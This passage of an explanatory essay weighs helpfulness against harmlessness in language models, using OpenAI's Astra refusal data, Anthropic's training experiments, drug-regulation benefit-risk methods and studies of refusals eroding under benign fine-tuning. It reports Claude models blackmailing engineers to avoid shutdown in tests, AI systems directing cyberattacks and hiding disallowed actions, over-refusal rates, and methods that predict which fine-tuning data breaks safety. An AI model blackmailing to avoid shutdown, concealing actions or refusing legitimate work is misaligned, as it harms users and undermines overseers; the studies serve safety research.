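The definition also affects the scores. On OpenAI's four-point scale, a bare refusal gets 1, safety advice gets 2 and a useful alternative gets 3. A model can therefore gain a point or two on malicious prompts by refusing more constructively, without doing more of what the user asked. This is an improvement, but not a reduction in over-refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims only for this kind of improvement, making refusals more informative without changing which prompts the model refuses. The stronger evidence that safe-completion training improves both helpfulness and safety is therefore the result on dual-use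 prompts, where the model was safer and slightly more helpful.

### GPT-6 Astra's robustness training

Two days before Astra's release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave no over-refusal rate beside these figures, but warned that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction for legitimate users than it ultimately wanted.

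OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports even larger improvements outside cybersecurity. Refusals of jailbreaks seeking the most severe biological help rose from 10.3% to 98.2%, and the equivalent figure for violence rose from 48.3% to 98.3%. OpenAI tested the model alone, without the separate filters it uses in its products.

The comparison somewhat favours Astra. Attacker models wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so a low score for GPT-5.6 Sol was to be expected. OpenAI also used attacker models to generate Astra's training data, so Astra may simply have learned to recognise their style. To check this, OpenAI took half the test prompts from an attacker kept out of training. The published table combines the two halves, but even if all of Astra's failures on the cybersecurity set came from the unfamiliar attacker, Astra would still have refused 83% of that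 attacker's prompts. It also did better than earlier models against unfamiliar attackers that adapted over several turns, so the improvement probably extends beyond the attacks used in training.

A high refusal rate on jailbreaks could still come from refusing more of everything. OpenAI acknowledged that the higher scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family, might partly reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) claimed that Astra was a Pareto improvement in handling unsafe requests and avoiding needless refusals. The system card supports the claim with a chart, but its text gives no over-refusal figures for that comparison. The chart covers difficult requests from ordinary use, not jailbreaks.

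For biology, the system card gives figures for both goals. This table converts them to error rates, so lower is better throughout.

| Biology requests | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Severe: unsafe replies | 4.2% | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| Dual-use: unsafe replies | 7.4% | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| Benign: over-refusal rate | 8.3% | 1.1% | 2.2% |

Between GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol, over-refusal fell sharply and unsafe replies became slightly more common. With Astra, over-refusal rose and unsafe replies became less common. Each step looks like a trade-off, yet Astra is better than GPT-5.5 Thinking on all three measures. This fits the idea that better training can improve both helpfulness and harmlessness over time, while developers still trade one against the other in a particular release. OpenAI gives no margins of error, so the differences of one or two points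 could also be noise.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found a similar pattern when it tested the models with safeguards in place. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and allowed 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99%. Part of this change may have come from the safeguards rather than the model's training.

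In cybersecurity, OpenAI relies on access controls to serve legitimate users whose work resembles an attack. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw is real. For vetted users of a programme called Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. OpenAI resolved this part of the conflict by vetting users, much as Wybitul had proposed, rather than through better training.

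### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Anthropic has tested a premise behind this view, that models learn good behaviour more reliably when training explains it. In earlier tests with fictional scenarios, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well. The average rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15% across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

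They then generated new training replies with system prompt instructions that encouraged the assistant to think about its ethical obligations, and removed those instructions before training, as OpenAI had done with its policy text. In these replies, the assistant explained why it was behaving well. The misconduct rate fell to about 3% after training on these replies.

A much smaller dataset worked equally well. In it, the assistant advised users facing ethical dilemmas, so the examples looked quite unlike the tests. The most important step was to have Claude rewrite each reply to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, misconduct stayed at 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut blackmail from 65% to 19%.

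Kutasov and colleagues also found that a model can do well on a safety test and still misbehave in other situations. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them. The researchers think a model falls back on what it learned from its original training text when safety training doesn't cover a situation. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) similarly attributes unsafe behaviour in reasoning models to the base model.

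These experiments support the idea that explanations generalise better than examples alone, but they measured Claude's own misconduct rather than its responses to users' requests. A model that refuses to blackmail an engineer might still help a user write a blackmail letter, or refuse to discuss blackmail with a novelist. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) covers more kinds of failure. Claude found training fixes for ten of them, one at a time, that improved the target benchmarks without reducing capabilities. But as with the alignment tax, stable capabilities don't rule out a rise in over-refusal.

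Kutasov and colleagues say it is not yet known whether their methods will keep working as models become more capable. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that Anthropic increasingly needed interpretability research (the study of a model's internal workings) to anticipate how training would shape its models' alignment. By then, Claude and other AI systems had directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and had tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

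## The view that a model should be judged like a drug, by benefits and harms together

The first two views disagree about whether a more helpful model has to be less harmless. People who hold a third view set that question aside. They think any change strong enough to do good is likely to do some harm as well, so side effects are normal and the real fault is approving a change on its benefit alone. They would not be surprised if a developer cut needless refusals and found more harmful replies in one category. They would ask whether anyone had looked for the harm, weighed it against the gain and told users about it.

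Drug regulators have weighed benefits and harms together for decades, and they have documented their method. It is more demanding than the slogan "benefits must outweigh risks" because it specifies whose benefits count, how certain the evidence has to be, and what happens when a harm is discovered after approval.

### What a regulator means by "safe"

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds it safe and effective for the use on its label. Because all drugs can have adverse effects, "safe" means that the benefits outweigh the risks under the conditions on the label, according to the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023). The same drug could therefore be safe as a treatment for advanced cancer but not for headaches.

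FDA reviewers organise this benefit-risk assessment in a framework with four rows. For each row they record the evidence and its uncertainties in one column, and their conclusions and reasons in another.

| Row | What reviewers consider | Example of an uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | How severe the disease is, whom it affects and which symptoms matter most | How the disease develops in different patients |
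| Current treatments | How well they work and which patients they fail | How well unapproved uses of other drugs work |
| Benefit | How large, lasting and important the effect is, and who gains most | Whether the effect persists in long-term use |
| Risk and risk management | How severe, frequent and reversible the harms are, and whether doctors can prevent them | How often rare harms occur |

The first two rows determine how much risk the FDA will tolerate, even though they don't concern the new drug itself. The FDA accepts more risk and uncertainty when a disease is serious and patients have no good alternative, and less when safer treatments exist or when healthy people would take the drug to prevent an illness.

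A drug with a serious risk can still be approved. The company may be able to show that a lower dose keeps most of the benefit, or that one group of patients gains enough to justify the risk even though patients in general do not. It also helps if patients can tell early whether the drug is working, because those who don't benefit can stop taking it.

The FDA weighs a drug's benefits and risks across the whole group of intended patients, so it can reject a risk that some of them might gladly accept. The FDA says it would refuse a drug with a significant risk and little benefit for most patients if nobody could identify in advance the few who would benefit more.

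### The effects table

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) developed a compact effects table that shows a drug's main benefits and harms together. Each row defines one effect and gives the results for the drug and a comparator, with a note on what remains uncertain. Assessors include only effects that could appreciably change the balance between benefits and harms.

EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project* (2014) illustrates the table with vandetanib, a drug for inoperable thyroid cancer. The agency calls the example hypothetical but took the figures from its own published assessment. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures.

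| Effect | Placebo | Vandetanib | Extra cases per 100 patients | Patients treated per extra case |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tumours shrank by at least 30% | 13% | 45% | 32.0 | 3.1 |
| Severe diarrhoea | 2.0% | 10.8% | 8.8 | 11.4 |
| Severe heart-rhythm problems | 1.0% | 13.4% | 12.4 | 8.1 |
| Severe infections | 36.4% | 49.8% | 13.4 | 7.5 |

The absolute risk difference is the rate with the drug minus the rate without it. Dividing 1 by that difference gives the number needed to treat (NNT) for a benefit, or the number needed to harm (NNH) for an adverse effect. For tumour shrinkage the difference is 0.32, so doctors have to treat about three patients for one more to respond. For severe diarrhoea the NNH is about 11.

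Relative risks can give a very different impression from absolute risks. Vandetanib made severe heart-rhythm problems 13 times as common and severe infections only 1.4 times as common, but it caused slightly more extra cases of infection than of heart-rhythm problems because infections were already frequent. The FDA asks companies to report both absolute and relative effects partly for this reason.

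NNT and NNH still aren't enough to decide whether to approve vandetanib. Treating 100 patients produces 32 extra responses and about 35 extra severe adverse events, although one patient may suffer several of these. A shrunken tumour and a bout of diarrhoea are not equally important. The benefit was also uncertain, because the median time before the cancer progressed or the patient died rose from 19.3 to 30.5 months, but the trial had shown no clear improvement in overall survival or quality of life. The EMA's example suggests restricting the drug to patients with symptoms and aggressive disease, and exploring a lower dose.

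### How the severity of the disease changes the verdict

Weighted scoring makes the value judgements explicit. The method is called multi-criteria decision analysis. In its additive form, which EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project* (2012) considers suitable for most drug approvals, the core of the calculation works like this:

1. Assessors put each effect on a scale from 0 for the worst realistic result to 100 for the best.
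2. They give each effect a weight by asking how much a move from the worst to the best result would matter compared with the same move on the other scales.
3. They multiply each score by its weight and add up the results.
4. They change the weights to see how easily the verdict reverses.

The next table applies this to vandetanib. It uses the EMA's scales, on which time without progression runs from 0 to 60 months and each harm from 0% to 100%. The 11.2 months gained are therefore worth 18.67 points. The two sets of weights are invented, one for a patient whose cancer is growing fast and the other for a patient whose cancer may cause no trouble for years.

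| Effect | Difference from placebo | Weight, aggressive cancer | Contribution | Weight, slow cancer | Contribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Time without progression | +18.67 | 60% | +11.20 | 20% | +3.73 |
| Severe diarrhoea | −8.80 | 5% | −0.44 | 10% | −0.88 |
| Severe heart-rhythm problems | −12.40 | 20% | −2.48 | 40% | −4.96 |
| Severe infections | −13.40 | 15% | −2.01 | 30% | −4.02 |
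| **Total** | | **100%** | **+6.27** | **100%** | **−6.13** |

With the same trial results, the drug beats placebo for the aggressive cancer and loses to it for the slow one. If the three harms keep the same weights relative to each other, the result reverses when delaying progression gets about 40% of the total weight. The EMA's charts show a result in green if a weight would have to move by more than 15 points to reverse it, and in red if a move of less than five points would reverse it. By that standard, both results are fairly robust.

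The right weight for each outcome depends on its scale. If assessors ran the heart-rhythm scale from 0% to 20% instead of 0% to 100%, the same trial result would count as 62 points instead of 12.4, and they would have to cut the weight to a fifth to compensate. Someone who picks a weight because "heart problems are serious", without looking at the scale, can easily reverse the answer.

The EMA tested such models on five drugs then under review. Each team of four to six assessors completed a model in less than a working day. On average, the assessors rated the approach above their usual process on all 20 items of a questionnaire. The project team still recommended full models only for difficult or contentious cases. EMA's *Regulatory and methodological standards to improve benefit-risk evaluation of medicines* (2014) contrasts numerical weighting with the FDA's structured but qualitative approach.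 The FDA calls its final judgement subjective.

European assessors also still rely on written argument. The EMA (2025) template requires them to state clearly whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and to quantify the trade-off "if possible". Two lead assessors first write their judgements independently, so the committee can see where reasonable people weigh the same evidence differently.

### How much worse is still acceptable

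Sometimes a regulator wants evidence that a drug doesn't increase one particular harm much. No trial can prove that the increase is exactly zero, so the regulator can set a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening that a new product may show and still count as no worse.

The FDA did something like this for diabetes drugs in 2008. Krentz and Hompesch, in *Cardiovascular Safety of New Drugs for Diabetes*, attribute the move mainly to the agency's bad experience with rosiglitazone, a widely prescribed drug that an analysis had linked to heart attacks. The FDA accepted lower blood sugar as a measure of benefit. But cardiovascular disease is the leading cause of death in people with diabetes, so a drug could lower blood sugar and still leave patients worse off.

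FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) told companies to compare cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, between patients who took the new drug and those who didn't. Dividing one rate by the other gives a risk ratio, and a 95% confidence interval gives the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data. The FDA's limits applied to the top of that range:

- At 1.8 or above, the company needed more evidence before it applied for approval.
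- Between 1.3 and 1.8, the FDA could approve the drug if the overall balance was favourable, but would generally require a further trial to get the upper bound below 1.3.
- Below 1.3, the company generally didn't need another cardiovascular trial.

A limit of 1.8 didn't mean that the FDA was happy with an 80% increase in heart attacks. The limit concerned what the data had ruled out. For rare events in two groups of equal size, the interval is approximately

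risk ratio × exp(±1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

where a and b are the numbers of events in the two groups. These invented results show what follows.

| Events with drug / without | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Consequence under the 2008 rule |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 15 / 15 | 1.00 | 0.49–2.05 | More evidence before applying |
| 30 / 30 | 1.00 | 0.60–1.66 | Possible approval, with a further trial |
| 150 / 150 | 1.00 | 0.80–1.25 | Generally no further trial |
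| 300 / 200 | 1.50 | 1.25–1.79 | Below 1.8, but not reassuring |

The first three drugs look equally safe and differ only in the amount of evidence. The last one has an upper bound below the higher limit, but its whole interval lies above 1, so it probably does cause heart attacks or strokes. The FDA anticipated this case and warned that an estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even with an upper bound below 1.8.

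Meeting the stricter limit required far more data. By the standard sample-size formula, a trial of a drug with no effect on the heart needs about 122 events for a 90% chance of meeting the 1.8 limit and about 611 for the 1.3 limit. If 2% of patients have an event each year, observing 611 events takes around 30,000 patient-years (one patient-year is one patient followed for one year).

None of the resulting trials found an increased risk of the harm that had prompted them, heart attacks and other events caused by blocked blood flow, according to the FDA's *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020). Some found a reduced risk, and RAPS's *FDA revamps safety testing* reports that the FDA then approved Jardiance and Victoza for preventing cardiovascular deaths in people with type 2 diabetes. But a drug could pass on the main measure and still cause a related harm. In the SAVOR-TIMI 53 trial, which had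 16,492 patients, the risk of cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke was the same with saxagliptin as with placebo, but 3.5% of patients on saxagliptin were admitted to hospital for heart failure, compared with 2.8% on placebo.

The FDA withdrew the 2008 rule in March 2020 and issued a draft with no fixed margin. The agency asked for at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure in late-stage trials, with 1,500 patients taking the drug for a year and 500 for two. At least 1,200 had to be over 65 or have kidney or cardiovascular disease, because such people would use the drug in practice. Further trials would depend on warning signs found during development. This approach uses patients and money more sensibly, but it relies more on someone noticing those signs.

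### Rofecoxib, natalizumab and opioids

**Rofecoxib** is the standard example of a drug whose benefit regulators recognised well before its harm. Merck sold it as Vioxx from 1999, as a painkiller gentler on the stomach than older drugs. In the VIGOR trial, which Bombardier and colleagues published in 2000, there were 0.6 serious complications, such as major stomach bleeding, per 100 patient-years with rofecoxib and 1.4 with naproxen, an older painkiller. But 0.4% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% on naproxen.

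VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib damaged the heart or naproxen protected it. Merck favoured the second explanation. The APPROVe trial, which had a placebo group, made that explanation untenable in 2004. Heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events occurred at a rate of 1.50 per 100 patient-years with rofecoxib and 0.78 with placebo, a ratio of 1.92. Merck withdrew the drug that September. Graham and colleagues later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

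The two trials suggest that for every 1,000 patient-years of use, rofecoxib prevented about eight serious stomach complications and caused about seven clotting events. The comparison is rough because the trials used different doses and different kinds of patient. Still, a drug with this balance would have been hard to justify for ordinary pain, particularly when patients could take other painkillers. The early evidence for the benefit was sound, but it could not have shown whether the drug harmed the heart.

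**Natalizumab** returned to the market despite a rarer but even more frightening side effect. The FDA approved it for multiple sclerosis in November 2004. Its makers, Biogen and Elan, suspended sales three months later, after patients developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that is often fatal. Two of the first three patients known to have developed it died.

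In the AFFIRM trial, disability worsened within two years in 17% of patients on natalizumab and 29% of those on placebo, so treating about eight patients prevented one from getting worse. Yousry and colleagues examined more than 3,000 people who had taken the drug in trials and put the risk of PML at about one in 1,000 over 18 months, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000. For every patient who developed PML, roughly 100 avoided a lasting loss of function.

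In June 2006 the FDA let natalizumab return under a programme that required prescribers, infusion centres and patients to enrol. Patients could not take other immunosuppressants with it, and staff checked for signs of PML before each infusion. Continued monitoring later helped doctors separate patients by risk. Bloomgren and colleagues reported in 2012 that the rate of PML was at most 0.09 per 1,000 in patients without antibodies to the virus that causes it. The rate was about 11 per 1,000 in patients who had the antibodies, had previously taken immunosuppressants and had used natalizumab for more than two years. An average of one or two per 1,000 would have been misleading for both groups.

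Opioids are harder to judge because they can also harm people who were not prescribed them. For controlled substances, the FDA considers the risks of misuse and accidental exposure to other people who may get the drug. Almost 280,000 people in the United States died of overdoses involving prescription opioids between 1999 and 2021, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In government surveys, about half of those who misused prescription painkillers had last got them from a friend or relative.

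The opioid tablet Opana ER shows how a safety improvement can cause harm. Its manufacturer, Endo, had made the tablet harder to crush so that people couldn't snort it. Many of them began injecting it instead, and shared needles contributed to an HIV outbreak in Indiana with 181 diagnosed cases in a year. In June 2017 the FDA asked Endo to stop selling the tablet, the first time it had made such a request for an opioid because of the public health consequences of abuse. The drug still relieved pain in patients who took it as prescribed, so reviewers who looked only at those patients would have missed the reason for withdrawing it.

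### Warnings, restrictions and monitoring after approval

Trials are too small to detect very rare harms, so the assessment continues for as long as a drug is on sale. The FDA collects reports of adverse events from companies, doctors and patients, and it can require further studies. When a new risk appears, the agency can respond in several ways.

The mildest step is usually a change to the label. A boxed warning is the most prominent kind of warning. According to UConn's pharmacy course material, it has no more than 20 lines of bullet points under a bold heading in capitals. In January 2025 the FDA added one to the label of glatiramer, a multiple sclerosis drug, for a rare but serious allergic reaction. That July it also required opioid manufacturers to update their labels' information on long-term use.

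If a warning isn't enough, the FDA can require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), such as the enrolment programme for natalizumab. Withdrawal is the last resort, and the FDA describes it as rare.

The FDA sometimes removes controls and warnings too. A warning can do harm if it puts off people who would benefit from the drug. In May 2026 the agency ended REMS controls for the risk of harm in pregnancy on four drugs of one class, according to Pharma Now's *FDA Removes ERA Embryofetal Toxicity REMS Requirements* (2026). It had concluded from two decades of data on human pregnancies that the controls were unnecessary. It kept the controls for liver damage on two related drugs. Pharmacy Times (2026) reported in February that the FDA had also approved new labels for a first batch of hormone therapies for menopause. The boxed warnings no longer mention heart disease, breast cancer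 or dementia, although oestrogen-only products that act on the whole body keep their warning about cancer of the womb lining.

On 9 November 2026, the FDA (2026) required all GLP-1 drugs, the class that includes Ozempic and Wegovy, to carry a warning about a potential increase in NAION, a rare eye condition that can cause permanent loss of vision in one eye. The first GLP-1 drug had reached the market in 2005.

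Much of the delay is explained by how rare NAION is. In people over 50, it occurs in 2.3 to 10.2 people per 100,000 each year, according to The Medical Letter's *In Brief* (2026). The 4,000 patient-years of exposure that the FDA now recommends for a new diabetes drug would therefore produce less than one case on average, even if the drug doubled the risk. If millions of people took the drug, the same doubling could mean dozens or hundreds of extra cases a year.

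The evidence for an increased risk is still weak. The trial analysis that informed the decision included only 15 probable cases, and animal data showed no mechanism, according to Pharmacy Times' *FDA Requires Class-Wide GLP-1 RA Labeling Changes for Potential NAION Risk* (2026). People who take these drugs also tend to have diabetes, obesity or high blood pressure, which raise the risk anyway. But a warning doesn't require proof of causation, and it burdens patients very little. If the drugs do double the risk, they would cause roughly one extra case per 10,000 to 43,000 patient-years. Some of the same drugs prevent heart attacks and kidney failure, so a label change looks proportionate and a withdrawal would not.

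### Where the system falls short

Weighing a drug's benefits against its harms requires evidence, and critics say that the FDA often approves drugs with too little of it. Stanford researchers found that the FDA approved more than two-thirds of its new drugs in 2024 on the basis of a single study, according to KFF Health News' *Many New Drugs Were Approved After Just One Study, Analysis Finds* (2026). One good trial can be convincing, particularly for a rare disease, but there is then no second trial that could reveal a mistake in the first.

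The FDA sometimes accepts limited evidence on the condition that the company gathers more later, and companies don't always do so. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) describes the case of Tavneos, a drug for a group of rare autoimmune diseases. FDA experts opposed its approval in 2021, partly because of "limited safety data". The agency approved it anyway and required a 300-patient safety study of liver damage and other risks. By late 2025 the company had enrolled 21 patients. Meanwhile, the FDA identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug had possibly or probably caused.

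Early in 2026, the FDA asked Amgen, the manufacturer, to withdraw Tavneos, but Amgen declined, as Jackson (2026) reported in *US FDA Wants Tavneos Pulled From Market, Amgen Declines*. The FDA also concluded that the original application had omitted an analysis and that it could no longer support the claim that Tavneos works. The agency offered Amgen a formal hearing, and the drug stayed on sale in the meantime, according to Prime Therapeutics' *Trending Topics & Drug Approvals* (2026).

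Conditional approval worked better, if slowly, for Zepzelca, a lung cancer drug. In 2020 the FDA granted it accelerated approval, which relies on early signs such as tumour shrinkage until a larger trial can confirm the benefit. The larger trial did not show longer survival, and the agency withdrew the approval for previously treated patients on 30 September 2026 (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). By then, patients had been taking the drug for six years. A separate approval, for use with another drug, remains in place.

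The frequency of such delays is disputed. *The scale of prolonged uncertainty* (2026) found that overdue confirmatory trials were still common in January 2026, and that one of the drugs concerned could be used by about 34,000 to 36,000 patients. An older analysis found that 54% of the studies the FDA requested in 2009 and 2010 were complete after five to six years. According to RAPS's *FDA disputes article*, FDA officials objected that the analysis mixed legally required studies with voluntary commitments and ignored justified delays. Accounting for these objections might change the percentage, but they don't address a case like Tavneos.

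Other critics think the FDA is too strict. *Blocking Breakthroughs* (2026), from the US campaign group Taxpayers Protection Alliance, argues that the agency turns down useful drugs over minor manufacturing problems or because a company ran its trials in only one region. The group's earlier work used five case studies, too few to show how often this happens. But its underlying point is reasonable. Patients harmed by an approved drug appear in adverse event reports, while patients who would have benefited from a rejected one don't appear anywhere, so a regulator may be tempted to give them too little weight.

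Because the judgement is partly subjective, reviewers can also be pressured. In late 2025 FDA staff raised concerns that a new voucher programme for speeding up reviews could become politicised (Al-Faruque 2025, *This Week*). A written framework makes such pressure easier to spot, because reviewers have to give reasons for each conclusion, but it can't stop a senior official from overruling them.

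## Does training for instruction-following weaken refusals?

Customers often retrain a language model after its developer has finished testing it. Most do so for innocent reasons, such as adapting the model to legal questions or a company's own code. Even fine-tuning on harmless examples can turn a model that refused nearly all harmful requests into one that helps with most of them.

Training for instruction-following doesn't always weaken refusals. The damage depends on how much of the model the training changes and which examples it uses, and adding a few dozen safety examples can reverse most of it. However, the studies with the most impressive repairs did not measure over-refusal.

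In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that training on ordinary instruction datasets weakened refusals in the models of the time. In 2024, Luxi He and colleagues tried to identify the harmless examples responsible by looking for ones that resembled harmful examples, either in the activations they produced or in the weight changes they would cause. Many of the examples they selected were lists or maths problems. Developers have added a lot of safety training since then, so it was reasonable to hope that newer models' refusals would weaken less.

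### A hundred harmless examples

The newer models tested in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) were no better at retaining their refusals after fine-tuning. The team started with two open-weight chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and made two more versions of each with extra safety training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. They then fine-tuned every version on 100 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and replies. This took only 25 weight updates, with 20 examples per step and five passes through the data.

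The next table gives attack success rates on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

| Model | Before | After 100 Alpaca examples | After 100 Dolly examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.1, about 10,000 extra | 0% | 59.6% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 73.6% |
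| Qwen2.5, 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 79.6% |
| Qwen2.5, about 10,000 extra | 0% | 67.5% | 67.8% |

The models given extra safety training scored perfectly on the harm test before fine-tuning, but the training protected them very little afterwards. The versions trained on 256 extra examples ended up worse than the released models in all four comparisons. A Llama model that learned its refusals through direct preference optimisation went from 0% to 67% on the test, so the weakness isn't limited to supervised fine-tuning. A good result on a harm test is evidently a poor guide to how a model will behave after fine-tuning.

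Other skills declined much less. Guo and colleagues taught the models to answer science questions and then gave them the same 100 Alpaca examples. Llama's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 77.4% and Qwen's from 96.1% to 91.4%. On questions about news articles, Llama's score fell from 46.2 to 39.8 and Qwen's from 39.4 to 37.9.

Llama's loss was still large. The released version's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, dropped from 68.6% to 55.0%. Guessing gets 25%, so Llama lost nearly a third of its advantage over guessing, while Qwen lost less than a tenth of its advantage.

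These figures are weaker evidence for a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness than they first appear, because they don't show a gain in helpfulness. Guo and colleagues didn't test whether the models had become better at following instructions, and the general test scores mostly fell. A customer who fine-tuned a model this way might make it both less useful and less safe. The loss of harmlessness could easily be missed. Someone who checked only Qwen's general knowledge would see a drop of a few points and have no reason to suspect that the model now complied with most harmful requests.

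### How much changes, and on which examples

Guo and colleagues' main experiment adjusted every weight in the model. LoRA, a method that takes less compute, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. With LoRA and the same 100 Alpaca examples, the attack success rate fell from 6.2% to 2.4% for the released Llama model and from 7.3% to 4.5% for Qwen. Llama's scores also rose slightly on two of the three general tests and barely changed on the third. A customer can therefore fine-tune a model lightly without making it less harmless.

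LoRA's protection weakened with more data. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, Llama's attack success rate with LoRA was 44.8%, while Qwen's was 9.1%. LoRA was also less reliable for the Llama versions with extra safety training, whose attack success rates reached 24.5% and 11.0% after just 100 examples.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, also used LoRA, this time for one pass through Dolly. They scored each reply from 0 to 1 according to how willingly and specifically it answered the harmful request. The average for Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning was 0.30, compared with 0.03 for the untouched model in a separate experiment. For Qwen2.5 the averages were 0.20 against 0.09 at 14 billion parameters, and 0.22 against 0.10 at 32 billion. The larger Qwen model was no safer than the smaller one. (An average of 0.30 doesn't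 mean that 30% of requests succeeded, since a larger number of half-useful replies could produce the same figure.)

The choice of examples can matter even more than the method. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, found a way to predict which harmless examples would do the most damage before training on them. They took 100 harmful prompts, each with a complying reply and a refusal, and compared the model's average activations on the two kinds of reply. The difference gave them a "compliance direction". Each training example then received the score

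(activations on the example's reply − activations on the model's own reply) · compliance direction

so an example scores highly if its reply looks more like compliance, inside the model, than what the model would have written anyway. In practice they used a cheaper approximation of the second term. They then fine-tuned three models with LoRA on the 1,000 riskiest examples, the 1,000 safest or 1,000 drawn at random. These are the attack success rates on DirectHarm4, a set of plainly harmful requests:

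| Model and dataset | Before | Random 1,000 | Riskiest 1,000 | Safest 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.8% | 36.8% | 63.8% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 12.8% | 37.0% | 91.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.0% | 26.3% | 47.0% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.0% | 21.5% | 84.8% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 9.5% | 26.3% | 45.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Dolly | 9.5% | 26.8% | 83.5% | 10.2% |

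In five of the six cases, training on the safest examples made the model less willing to help with harmful requests than before. This suggests that training a model to follow instructions does not always weaken its refusals.

The risky examples in Dolly tended to be brainstorming and open-ended questions with long replies. One asked for views on parenting. Another explained how to convince your mother you have a fever by holding a thermometer against a lightbulb, which suggests that datasets considered benign can include some questionable examples. The safe examples were mostly classification tasks and questions about a supplied passage, with short answers.

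That difference in length makes the last column harder to interpret. A model trained on one-line answers may also answer harmful requests in one line, and a judge may rate those answers safe because they contain so little. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how useful the models were afterwards, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from better refusals and how much from shorter answers.

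The result also depends on the test. Training on the same random examples more than doubled Qwen's attack success rate on DirectHarm4 but slightly lowered it on HEx-PHI, from 10.7% to 9.3%. A customer who ran only HEx-PHI would have seen no sign of a problem.

All of these experiments used open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues leave open whether the largest commercial models are as fragile.

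### Why refusals give way

Refusals can collapse even when the harmless training examples conflict little with safety training, though more conflict can make the damage worse. Examples conflict when they push the model's weights in the opposite direction to its safety training, an idea close to the argument that helpfulness and harmlessness compete for the same parts of a network. Guo and colleagues tested the effect of conflict by choosing the 100 Alpaca examples whose updates least resembled those from harmful data. The released Llama model's attack success rate was then 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. With a second way of ranking examples, the low-conflict set gave 66.7%, and for the version with about 10,000 safety examples it gave a higher attack success rate than random examples did, at 70.6% against 63.4%.

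Most of the evidence suggests that fine-tuning does not make a model forget what is harmful. Zhang and colleagues measured Llama 3's activations at the end of each harmful prompt, just before it began to reply. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the measure of perceived harm had hardly changed, while the measure of compliance had risen sharply in the later layers. Harmful and harmless prompts also remained clearly separate in the model's activations. Guo and colleagues found something similar when they examined which words each layer of a fine-tuned Llama favoured. Support for refusal words still grew from layer to layer, but support for compliance words appeared earlier and grew larger.

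Orgad and colleagues studied the same question by finding the weights that models needed to write harmful replies, about one weight in every 100,000 to 200,000, and setting them to zero. The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. Recognising harm and producing it seem to depend on largely different weights, so training can alter one without much affecting the other.

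Guo and colleagues go further and locate the failure in the model's last layers. They measured "sharpness", roughly how strongly a small change to the weights affects the model's refusals. If the sharpness in some direction is λ, moving the weights a short distance α in that direction changes the model's behaviour on harmful requests by about

½ × λ × α²

After fine-tuning, sharpness in part of the final layer was 11.2 times as high for refusals but only 1.2 times as high for science questions. This would explain why refusals are much more fragile than knowledge.

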